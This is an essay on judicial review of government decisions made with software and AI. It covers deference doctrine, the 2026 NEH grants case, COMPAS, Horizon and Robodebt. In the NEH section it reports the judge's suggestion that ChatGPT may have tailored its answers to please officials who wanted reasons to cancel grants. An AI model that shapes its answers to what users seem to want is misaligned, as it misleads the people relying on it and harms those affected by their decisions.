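The *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* raises a different concern, that judges will decide case by case, without a principle, whether to call a question "law" or "discretion." It argues that the justices could have decided for themselves what a "detailed" report must contain, as they have done with equally vague words in other statutes. Instead they treated the matter as one of agency discretion and explained why in only a few sentences. The label mattered less before 2024, because agencies received deference on law as well. The comment cites a 2008 analysis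 by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, in which courts upheld about 64% of the decisions of two agencies under either kind of review. Now an agency's answer gets a great deal of weight if the court calls the question "discretion," but has no binding weight if the court calls it "law."

The 64% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since agencies may take more risks where they expect deference and so lose just as often. But the criticism of the label is sound. An agency that wants the same treatment for a benefits model would still have difficulty relying on *Seven County*, because the justices emphasised that the environmental statute requires agencies to study a project's consequences but doesn't prescribe a result. Disability law, by contrast, determines whether a person gets paid.

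### The 2026 debate about facts

Some scholars argue that courts shouldn't defer to agencies on facts either. They say such deference violates the separation of powers, especially in disputes over private rights, because it lets the executive branch do part of a court's job. Miller, in *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026), responds by citing *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 Supreme Court case. The Court held that when the government seeks a financial penalty for securities fraud, the accused is entitled to a jury, so an agency tribunal can't decide the case. Miller concludes that the private disputes that worry the critics mostly belong in court from the start. Agencies can still decide cases about "public rights", which include government benefits, and in those cases Congress may let agencies find the facts and tell courts to defer to their findings.

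On this view, deference is safe in the woman's case. A critic could reply that the Supreme Court has treated welfare benefits as a kind of property since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). But that ruling entitles people to a fair hearing before they lose welfare, and the agency can hold the hearing itself. The potential caseload also makes judges unlikely to abandon deference, although it doesn't make deference constitutional. According to Miller, the Social Security Administration hears over 650,000 cases a year. If a tenth of them led to fresh trials in federal court, each of the roughly 680 district judgeships would have almost 100 more trials a year.

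In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously accepted more deference of this kind in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, a family's asylum case. The question was whether undisputed facts amounted to "persecution", which is a mixed question because it requires applying a legal term to facts. The justices held that immigration law requires courts to defer on the whole question. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) quotes their reasoning that Congress meant "the entirety" of the determination to receive deference. According to Dallas's *Court unanimously sides with government in immigration dispute* (2026), applicants need evidence so strong that no reasonable fact-finder could reject their claim.

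The family had argued that *Loper Bright* required *de novo* review. Justice Jackson replied in a footnote that it doesn't apply when a statute itself orders deferential review. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* (2026) points out that this leaves open how courts should review mixed questions when no statute orders deference. The gap probably won't help the woman, because the Social Security Act makes the agency's factual findings conclusive if substantial evidence supports them. The immigration provision is also about findings of fact, so a court could easily treat "she is able to work" as the justices treated "this was not persecution".

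### How the agency has to reach its decision

Even when courts defer to an agency on facts, the agency must explain its decision, and a court judges the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers had bought shares in their company while it was reorganising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them benefit, relying on principles from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the refusal, and would not uphold it on grounds the Commission might have used but hadn't.

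If the record in the woman's case contains only a recommendation and a click, the agency's lawyers can't supply the missing reasons by presenting a careful medical argument to the judge. But even if she wins, the agency could reopen her file, write proper reasons and end the benefit again. After *Chenery*, the Commission reached the same result again with reasons based on its own experience, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947.

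In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock brokers challenged the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them at the Kansas City stockyards. They claimed that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear," meaning that he had to consider the evidence and argument himself. Assistants could collect, sift and summarise the evidence, but he could not just sign what they gave him.

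A caseworker who approves a recommendation without reading the file seems to break this rule. But a court normally reviews the agency's final decision, so if an official who heard the woman's appeal studied the whole file, the caseworker's two-minute approval would matter much less.

The *Morgan* rule is also hard to enforce. The brokers' lawyers questioned the Secretary about how he reached his decision, and when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices disapproved. They said courts shouldn't probe an official's mental processes any more than a judge's. A computer log that shows how long a file was open might avoid this problem, since nobody has to question the official to get it. But the woman would first have to persuade the court to look at the log, because it may not be in the administrative record.

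Her lawyer would also face the *presumption of regularity*, under which courts presume that officials have done their duty properly unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. A judge would therefore start by assuming that the caseworker considered the file. The presumption concerns people's conduct and doesn't establish that the model's output was right.

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a case about a motorway through a park in Memphis, the Supreme Court applied the presumption of regularity but still required a "thorough, probing, in-depth review". If the record didn't explain the decision, the trial court could ask officials to explain it. If officials had made formal findings at the time, a challenger could question them about their thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. A two-minute approval is hardly evidence of bad faith,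 though it may be evidence of carelessness. The agency would find it much harder to explain a log showing hundreds of approvals in a row, each after a few seconds.

### Sorting the disability case

Suppose the woman's disability benefit came from the Social Security Administration. With some exceptions, the agency may end it only if her condition has medically improved and she can now do substantial work. The model's recommendation is a single line, but a court would have to separate the questions behind it.

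| Question | Kind | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statute allow a gap in treatment to count as medical improvement? | Law | *De novo*, with *Skidmore* weight for the agency's view |
| Does her latest medical report show that she can stand for six hours a day? | Fact | Substantial evidence |
| Will her back hold up if she returns to full-time work? | Prediction about one person | Substantial evidence |
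| How many wrong recommendations will the model make next year? | Technical prediction | Arbitrary-and-capricious, perhaps with the extra deference of *Baltimore Gas* |
| How many people may wrongly lose a benefit in return for lower costs? | Policy | Arbitrary-and-capricious |

The first answer changes if Congress gave the agency power to define "medical improvement". The court would then check whether the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly.

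A policy choice built into a model can look like a fact. Suppose officials set a model to recommend ending a benefit whenever it estimates at least a 70% chance that the person can work. Even if the estimates are accurate, 30 of every 100 people exactly at that threshold can't work. The model predicts each person's ability to work, but officials made a policy choice when they set the threshold at 70% rather than 90%. Under *State Farm*, a court could ask why the agency chose 70% and whether it considered the people who would wrongly lose their income. The judge would probably need documents from outside the person's file to answer those questions.

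Both sides would also argue about whether the question is one of law or fact. Her lawyer would claim that the statute never allows a gap in treatment to count as improvement, which is a question of law that a judge decides afresh. The agency would reply that the gap was only one piece of evidence about her health, so the court should uphold the finding if a reasonable person could accept it. Depending on how the court classifies the question, it could give the weight the model put on the gap no deference or a lot.

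### Reasonableness review in Canada

Canadian courts rely less on these labels. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges should normally ask whether an official's decision was reasonable, on both law and fact, unless the legislature prescribes a different standard. Courts decide for themselves on constitutional questions, legal questions of central importance to the legal system, and disputes about which of two tribunals has jurisdiction. If a statute provides a right of appeal to a court, ordinary appeal standards apply, so the court answers legal questions for itself.

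Canadian courts thus defer to agencies more on ordinary questions of law than US courts have since 2024. The Canadian justices presume that they should defer because the legislature chose to give the decision to the agency, much as *Chevron* relied on delegation. They no longer base this presumption on expertise, although an official can demonstrate expertise in the reasons for a decision.

Canadian courts require more of those reasons than courts usually do under substantial-evidence review. The judge starts with the official's explanation and looks for a coherent line of reasoning that fits the facts and the law. The official must respond to the person's main arguments, and must explain more when the decision would seriously harm that person, as the loss of a disabled person's income surely would. If the official had to give reasons and supplied only the model's recommendation, the decision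 would probably fail review, even if the file contained enough evidence to support it.

Vavilov was born in Toronto to undercover Russian spies. A citizenship official decided that he wasn't Canadian, under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. The justices found this unreasonable because the official hadn't addressed strong signs that the exception covered only parents with diplomatic immunity. Canadian courts usually send an unreasonable decision back to the agency, but the justices saw only one possible answer in this case and let him keep his citizenship. The woman could expect a court to settle her case the same way only if the medical evidence was just as clear.

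## How courts have treated government decisions made with software

Judges in several countries have reviewed decisions that officials made with software. The most recent major American case involved grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, books and exhibitions. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of these grants, worth over $100 million, after an official used ChatGPT to help choose them. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grant holders sued in the Southern District of New York and won on 7 May 2026. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) held that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that the officials behind them had no power to make them.

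### A chatbot and an undefined term

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. In response, staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the awards made since January 2021 as low, medium, high or not applicable, according to how closely each seemed to relate to DEI and other subjects the president opposed. In March they sent the ratings to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's new cost-cutting office.

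Both men were in their twenties. Before joining the administration, neither had worked in government, administered grants or judged the merit of a humanities project. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then went back to the grants that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The chatbot had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox never defined DEI for it, and he admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term. Neither official read the grant applications.

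A question that includes "at all" invites a yes. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum's new exhibition because the museum wanted it to be "inclusive". It also answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws and a project to digitise old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra. McMahon thought it plausible, but did not find, that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to please the user. ChatGPT sometimes answered no, and the loose question and missing definition could explain many of the strange answers.

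Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, was better able to notice such mistakes, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he emailed Fox that the government had no justification for cancelling a project if the explanation showed no connection to DEI. He added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff then typed McDonald's signature on the termination letters and sent them.

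McDonald later testified that some of the explanations made no sense. He knew enough to question the output, and the statute gave his office power over grants, but two people who had neither that knowledge nor that power overruled him. A regulator who looked only at the signature on the letters would have concluded that a competent official made the decision.

### Whose classification was it?

The government argued that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, set the criterion, and copied the answers into the lists it used to cancel grants. She wrote that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

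The evidence of adoption was strong. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a case in which he had read an explanation, disagreed with it and left the grant in place. He also defended some of the answers under oath. For instance, he agreed that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people after the American Civil War, counted as DEI because it focused on "a specific race".

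An agency that reviewed the output more carefully would probably still be responsible for whatever it adopted. If Fox had rejected half of ChatGPT's answers, he would have been responsible for the half he accepted. Careful review would have helped him avoid unlawful classifications, but it wouldn't have shifted responsibility for the remaining ones to the chatbot or the company that sells it.

### What the ruling rests on

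McMahon gave three grounds, and all of them would have applied if Fox had sorted the grants by hand using the same criteria.

Congress gave the NEH's funding decisions to its chairperson, who acts with the advice of a council of private citizens. It gave DOGE no role in them, and the president had ordered DOGE only to advise agencies. DOGE's officials therefore acted without statutory authority, regardless of how good their method was.

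The cancellations also violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may choose its own message, but NEH grants support the work of private scholars and institutions, so officials can't cancel them because they dislike the views expressed. The judge found that 1,057 grants lost their funding only because officials linked them to DEI. She held separately that officials had penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration. She wrote that many of the classifications were incoherent, but that this didn't affect the result because officials had still tried to single out disfavoured ideas.

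Finally, the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's explanation showed that it had marked a project as DEI solely because the project concerned people of a particular race, sex or other protected group. For example, it marked discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read literature about war. The government needed a compelling reason to classify grants by race, and McMahon found none. She added that these classifications would fail even the most lenient constitutional test, which requires only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

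According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, the judge ordered the government to withdraw its termination letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. Other judges don't have to follow a district court's ruling, and an appeal would go to the Second Circuit appeals court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still listed the case as ongoing in late August 2026.

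### What it leaves undecided about deference

The plaintiffs also claimed that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act, because nobody had considered the grants individually. This claim would have required a court to decide whether an agency explains its choice rationally when it adopts ChatGPT's one-sentence answers without checking them.

McMahon didn't decide the claim that using ChatGPT to select grants was arbitrary. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether district courts can hear such claims about cancelled grants, since disputes over money the government owes under a contract belong in a different court. The claim couldn't have won the grant holders anything more, so she left it open. Her ruling therefore doesn't establish whether such use is arbitrary, or whether it would be lawful if done properly.

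She also didn't have to decide how much weight a court should give to the conclusions of a competent agency that uses a tested model. DOGE had no expertise in the humanities and no power over the grants. The government did ask for a kind of deference, citing the principle that judges shouldn't assess the "wisdom, fairness, or logic" of policy choices. She replied that this principle doesn't protect classifications by race or restrictions on speech. An agency that uses a model to estimate whether someone's back will improve would have a much stronger case for deference.

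An earlier ruling in the same litigation may help more people in the disability claimant's position. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete administrative record. The documents didn't show who had selected the grants, by what criteria, or that anyone had used AI. In December 2025 the court held that it couldn't review a decision on a record that left out the reasoning and materials behind it. It ordered the government to supply the missing material and allowed the grant holders to demand evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first to mention ChatGPT.

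The emails and testimony changed the outcome of one claim. Earlier in 2025, before the grant holders had received them, McMahon had found that they were not yet likely to prove that DOGE lacked authority. With the new evidence, the grant holders won that claim without a trial. The termination letters had mentioned the president's agenda but not ChatGPT, so the grant holders could hardly have learned of its use without the lawsuit.

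A court will normally accept the record an agency submits unless there is a sign that it is incomplete. In the grants case, the lack of any explanation of how officials chose the grants was such a sign. A disability file that contains a model's recommendation and a caseworker's approval looks more complete, so the woman's lawyer would find it harder to obtain anything the agency left out.

### Was a person deciding?

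Most earlier cases involved formulas or ordinary office software, and in three of them the result depended largely on what the official had done.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't test the score's accuracy because COMPAS's developer kept the formula secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the program shouldn't have taken his sex into account.

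The court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the answers and public records that had gone into the score, although he couldn't see how the program weighed them. The trial judge had other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed it without COMPAS. The court also limited future use of the scores. Judges can't use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn about its weaknesses, such as the fact that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

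Loomis could check the inputs, which is useful because a wrong conviction date could raise the score, but he couldn't find out whether the formula gave too much weight to a correct answer. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court didn't understand COMPAS well enough and that her colleagues had refused to let its maker file a brief about it. The required warnings are a weak remedy because they may not overcome automation bias.

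In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered the more basic question of whether a computer-generated letter was a decision at all. A tax official had entered information into a program that produced letters from a template. The letter told Mr Pintarich that he could pay about A$839,000 by a certain date, and that this sum included the interest on his tax debt. He paid. The tax office then claimed more interest, saying that the official had never decided to waive it and hadn't read the letter before it went out.

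The Full Federal Court accepted this by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. Nobody had reached the conclusion in the letter. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the law had to adapt to governments that increasingly make decisions without any human thought, and that people should be able to rely on the contents of an official letter.

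Kerr's view is more persuasive on the facts, because the tax office chose the template and the taxpayer could not have known that the official hadn't read the letter. The majority's test lets an agency disown its software, which McMahon refused to let the American government do eight years later. The test can also work against an agency. If a benefit continues until someone decides to end it, a claimant could argue that a caseworker who approves recommendations without thinking has not made a decision. Australian legislation avoids this problem in some areas, including social security, by treating certain computer decisions as those of an official.

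In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant wanted a work permit to start an elevator business. An officer refused, partly out of doubt that the applicant would leave Canada when the permit ended. The applicant objected to the officer's use of Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that gathers information from applications so that officers can process them faster. The Federal Court upheld the refusal. It held that an officer, not the software, had made the decision, and that the question was whether the decision was reasonable. The court said that treating the use of AI as decisive would "elevate process over substance".

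This approach follows naturally from *Vavilov*, the Canadian case that makes judges start with the official's reasons. It works well if those reasons show what the official thought, but less well if software suggested them or influenced which documents the official opened, because the written decision would look the same either way. The judge in the New York case could see ChatGPT's influence only because Fox had saved its answers in his spreadsheets.

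### Could the person affected check the calculation?

Other courts asked whether people could understand and challenge the software's result. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) concerned a formula that Idaho used to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Many budgets fell sharply. The state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret, and its notices didn't explain why a person's budget had fallen. Recipients claimed that Idaho had taken away their benefits without due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

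The plaintiffs won in federal court. Once their experts could examine the formula, they found serious statistical flaws. Idaho had discarded about two-thirds of the records it had collected to build the formula because they contained gaps or implausible entries. The judge held that the formula was too unreliable to set budgets and that it took away benefits arbitrarily. An appeal couldn't fix these problems, because a person with a severe disability may not manage to bring one, and the next budget would come from the same formula.

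In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a Texas school district used scores from a private company's software to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with that of other pupils in the state. The company kept its method secret, and the district didn't check the scores itself. Because correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's, the district wouldn't rerun the analysis to fix a single mistake.

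A federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. He reasoned that teachers could lose their jobs through a calculation error that neither they nor the district could find. He didn't order the company to disclose its formula. He wrote that if a public body's use of a secret formula violates due process, a court can stop that use without making the formula public. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

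The teachers also argued that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for dismissal, but they lost that claim. The judge accepted that the constitutional test of rationality lets governments use imprecise methods. Evidence that failed to show the scores were irrational could still show that the procedure was unfair, because a fair procedure depends on whether a person can find a mistake in their score, even if the scores are useful on average.

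In 2016, Arkansas's human services department began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled people, which nurses had previously set using their own judgment. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued, because the department had probably failed to give the proper public notice that state law required for a new rule. A trial judge blocked the system on that ground in 2018. The litigation also revealed that the software had miscalculated some people's hours because it handled conditions such as cerebral palsy incorrectly. Giving proper notice would not in itself have corrected these errors, though public comments might have exposed them.

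The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, also focused on disclosure when it considered the AERIUS program in May 2017. Dutch authorities used AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen from farms and other sources would land on protected nature sites, and relied on the results when granting permits. Environmental groups objected to several permits for livestock farms. The court warned that a partly automated decision can become a "black box" to the people it affects and leave them at a disadvantage against the government.

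The court held that the responsible ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the AERIUS software in full, in good time and without being asked. Otherwise opponents couldn't challenge the permits effectively and judges couldn't review them properly. Two years later the court struck down the whole nitrogen programme because the government had issued permits based on future benefits from nature restoration that it couldn't be certain of. Opponents could make that argument without finding a bug in AERIUS, because the mistake was in the policy assumptions.

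An algorithm assigned teachers to Italian schools as part of a national hiring plan. Some teachers ended up far from home or at the wrong level of school, although they ranked above colleagues who got better posts, and they couldn't find out why. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for them in April 2019. It approved of automation for large, standardised procedures but treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in code. People therefore had to be able to find out who wrote it, which data it used and how it set priorities, and a judge had to be able to review it fully.

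In a second ruling that December, the same court added that automated decisions must not discriminate and that a human must be able to check, confirm or reject them. The Italian approach leaves judges little room to defer to the code. If a formula is a legal rule, a judge can ask whether it agrees with the statute, as American judges do with other questions of law.

South Wales Police used live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer looked at each match before anyone acted on it. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality because it hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer wouldn't disclose the software's training data. The judges didn't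 accept the officer's check as a substitute for investigating, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces. They didn't find that the software was biased.

### What the judges examined

| Case | What mattered most | What happened to the government's use of the software |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016) | The judge's own reasons, and the defendant's access to the inputs | Allowed, with limits and warnings |
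| *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Idaho, 2016) | Whether the formula was reliable | Lost |
| *Houston Federation of Teachers* (Texas, 2017) | Whether teachers could verify their scores | Due process claim sent to trial, then settled |
| *Ledgerwood* (Arkansas, 2017) | Whether the public had proper notice | Blocked |
| AERIUS (Netherlands, 2017) | Whether opponents could examine the assumptions | Allowed only with full disclosure |
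| *Pintarich* (Australia, 2018) | Whether an official had reached a conclusion | Government not bound by its letter |
| Council of State (Italy, 2019) | Whether teachers and judges could understand the algorithm | Assignments annulled |
| *Bridges* (England, 2020) | Whether the police had investigated bias | Found unlawful as used |
| *Haghshenas* (Canada, 2023) | Whether the officer's decision was reasonable | Upheld |
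| NEH grants (New York, 2026) | The officials' criteria and legal power | Cancellations struck down |

Among these cases, only the Idaho judgment depended on whether the software was statistically sound. Judges more often asked about disclosure, notice, reasons and legal power, which are familiar questions they can answer without learning statistics. This approach is sensible when the person affected has been denied basic information, because a judge can see that a teacher has no way to check her score even if the judge can't tell whether the score is wrong.

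But an agency can meet those requirements and still use a poor model. Suppose the welfare agency publishes its disability model's formula and data, gives proper notice and explains each recommendation. It would have a good answer to the objections in the Dutch, Arkansas and Houston cases, even if 5% of its recommendations to end a benefit were wrong. The woman would then need an argument like the one in Idaho, and experts to support it. The Idaho claimants sued as a group, with lawyers from a civil liberties organisation, and could share that work, which would be much harder for a single claimant who had lost one benefit.

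These ten cases are not a representative sample. People rarely sue over software they don't know about, and agencies may settle the weakest cases before a judge rules. The cases can show which arguments judges have accepted, but not how often governments use software unlawfully.

None of the ten courts gave an output extra weight because software had produced it. The Houston judge came closest by accepting that using inaccurate scores could still be rational, but he would have applied the same lenient test to a rating by a school principal. In *Loomis* the court allowed the use of a secret formula without treating its score as correct. The Canadian court deferred to the visa officer, and to the software only indirectly.

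That indirect benefit could become important in the United States. McMahon held that an agency is responsible for the classifications it adopts. Her ruling doesn't support deference to those classifications, though an agency might argue that if an output counts as its own finding when it is unlawful, it should also count as its own finding when a court applies the substantial-evidence standard. McMahon decided who was responsible for a classification, and an agency can be responsible for a conclusion that it has no good evidence for. The welfare agency would still have to show that the woman's medical file supports what the model recommended.

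## Rules that presume a computer's output is correct

If a court presumed that the disability model's output was correct, the welfare agency could at first rely on the recommendation alone. The woman would have to answer it with her own evidence.

Under a presumption, the agency first proves a simple fact, such as that its computer produced this document, and the court then assumes a second fact, such as that the computer was working properly. A weaker presumption shifts only the burden of *production*, which means the woman has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find the output wrong. If she does, the presumption disappears and the agency has to prove its case in the ordinary way. A stronger presumption shifts the burden of *persuasion*, which means she has to persuade the judge that the output is wrong.

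If she has a letter from her doctor that contradicts the model, the agency would probably have to defend the recommendation under the weaker presumption. Under the stronger one, a judge who found the letter and the recommendation equally convincing would have to rule against her.

She at least has a doctor, but in other disputes only the computer's own logs and error reports could show that it was wrong, and the other side holds them. A judge may want some sign of a fault before ordering disclosure, while the person disputing the output may need the records to find one. A court can solve this problem by ordering disclosure first, or by counting the missing records against the side that withholds them. English courts did neither for most of the people the Post Office prosecuted.

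### Section 69 and its repeal

English criminal courts used to apply the opposite rule. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who wanted to use a statement in a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the statement inaccurate, and that "at all material times the computer was operating properly" (Solicitors Journal, *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*).

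A signed certificate from someone responsible for the computer could be enough to show that it had been working properly. In *R v Shephard* (1993), Britain's highest court accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, although she wasn't a computer expert.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It thought compliance was getting harder as computers became more complex, and that the section did little good because most computer errors were either obvious or came from wrong data. The barrister Paul Marshall calls this reasoning a "colossal" error, according to Solicitors Journal. He has a point, since a program that records the same payment twice, for example, produces a plausible balance, so the error isn't obvious.

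The Post Office also argued for repeal in its response to the Law Commission's consultation. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from April 2000, and did not replace it. Courts then relied on an older presumption that mechanical instruments are working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Judges had applied it to devices such as traffic lights. It resembles the presumption of regularity but applies to machines rather than officials.

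### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

Horizon was the accounting system that the Japanese technology company Fujitsu supplied to Post Office branches from 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran the branches and had to cover any shortfall themselves. The Post Office could also prosecute them itself. Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites a higher reported figure of more than 900 from 1999, probably because that figure includes cases brought by other prosecutors.

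Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed the software when Horizon showed about £74,000 missing. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for fuller records of the system but did not get them. In 2010 a jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Lee Castleton faced a civil claim for about £26,000 and had to represent himself. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

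The Post Office knew that Horizon had bugs that subpostmasters couldn't see, but it didn't tell the people it prosecuted. After 555 subpostmasters sued together, the High Court found in 2019 that the system was unreliable. Appeal judges quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament in 2024 cleared most of the remaining subpostmasters. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money trying to prevent subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault. Defendants were always allowed to rebut the presumption that Horizon was working correctly, but none could have paid for that legal challenge alone.

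The presumption's share of the blame is less clear. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. The Ministry of Justice's January 2025 press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. At Misra's trial, the prosecution even called a Fujitsu engineer to vouch for the system.

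Section 69 didn't prevent such cases either. It was still in force when some branches used Capture, Horizon's predecessor. In the House of Lords transcript *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Beamish says that Capture was faulty too and that he thinks fewer than 30 people have cases in this category.

The presumption may have done most of its harm before trial. Prosecutors have little reason to check whether a system works if they don't have to prove it. Defence lawyers also have a reason to recommend a guilty plea when they can't prove that the system failed, and many subpostmasters pleaded guilty.

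### Where the English reform stands

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption. The call for evidence ran from 21 January to 15 April. The ministry worried that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked would slow down trials, since a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents. It suggested that text messages and social media posts might need different treatment from evidence that software generates.

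By February 2026 the government still hadn't changed the law, so several members of the House of Lords tried to change it through the Victims and Courts Bill. Under their amendment, prosecutors would have had to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that the hardware and software they relied on were reliable. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), partly because of the growing use of AI.

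The Lords debated a redrafted version on 10 March. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Keen, for the Conservative opposition, said the need to remove the presumption was "now clear". But members expected the government to leave the presumption in place and offer only a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run. Lady Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how people could challenge a computer error without proper access to the system.

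The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026), but nothing public suggests that the promised fix has followed. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, met on 12 June, and its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), contain no item on computer evidence. At that meeting the committee agreed that its rules can't determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because judge-made law governs that. The presumption is judge-made too, so the committee could probably change how parties challenge computer evidence but not abolish the presumption. Its next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), leaves the rules on expert and hearsay evidence unchanged.

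In September 2026 the ministry's website still listed the call for evidence simply as closed. The presumption therefore appears to still be in force, 20 months after the ministry said that Horizon had proved it flawed.

### Robodebt

An Australian government department reversed the burden of proof without a statute or court ruling that allowed it to. Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the department compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the software spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

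Suppose a man earned A\$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half. He correctly reported no earnings while he was on benefits, but the software averages his income to A\$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year and finds A\$13,000 of undeclared income. To disprove it, he needs payslips or bank statements that may be several years old. The mistake is the assumption that he earned the same amount all year. No test for software bugs would find it, because the tax record and the arithmetic are both correct.

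The law required the government to establish the debt. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, said so in several decisions in 2017. The department didn't appeal those decisions, so no court ruled on the question, and it kept sending debt notices. In November 2019, the government conceded in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case that averaged income alone couldn't establish her debt. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A\$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Most of them had never gone to court, and the department could keep relying on an argument the tribunal had rejected by accepting its losses in individual cases.

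### Printouts and breath tests

California has a much narrower presumption. Section 1552 of its Evidence Code presumes that a printout accurately represents the information in the computer. If someone produces evidence that it doesn't, the side relying on the printout must prove that it is more likely than not accurate. In *People v. Hawkins* (2002), a California appeals court held that the presumption covers only whether the computer printed its contents properly, not whether those contents are true. In the woman's case, a printout would show what the model recommended, but not that she can work.

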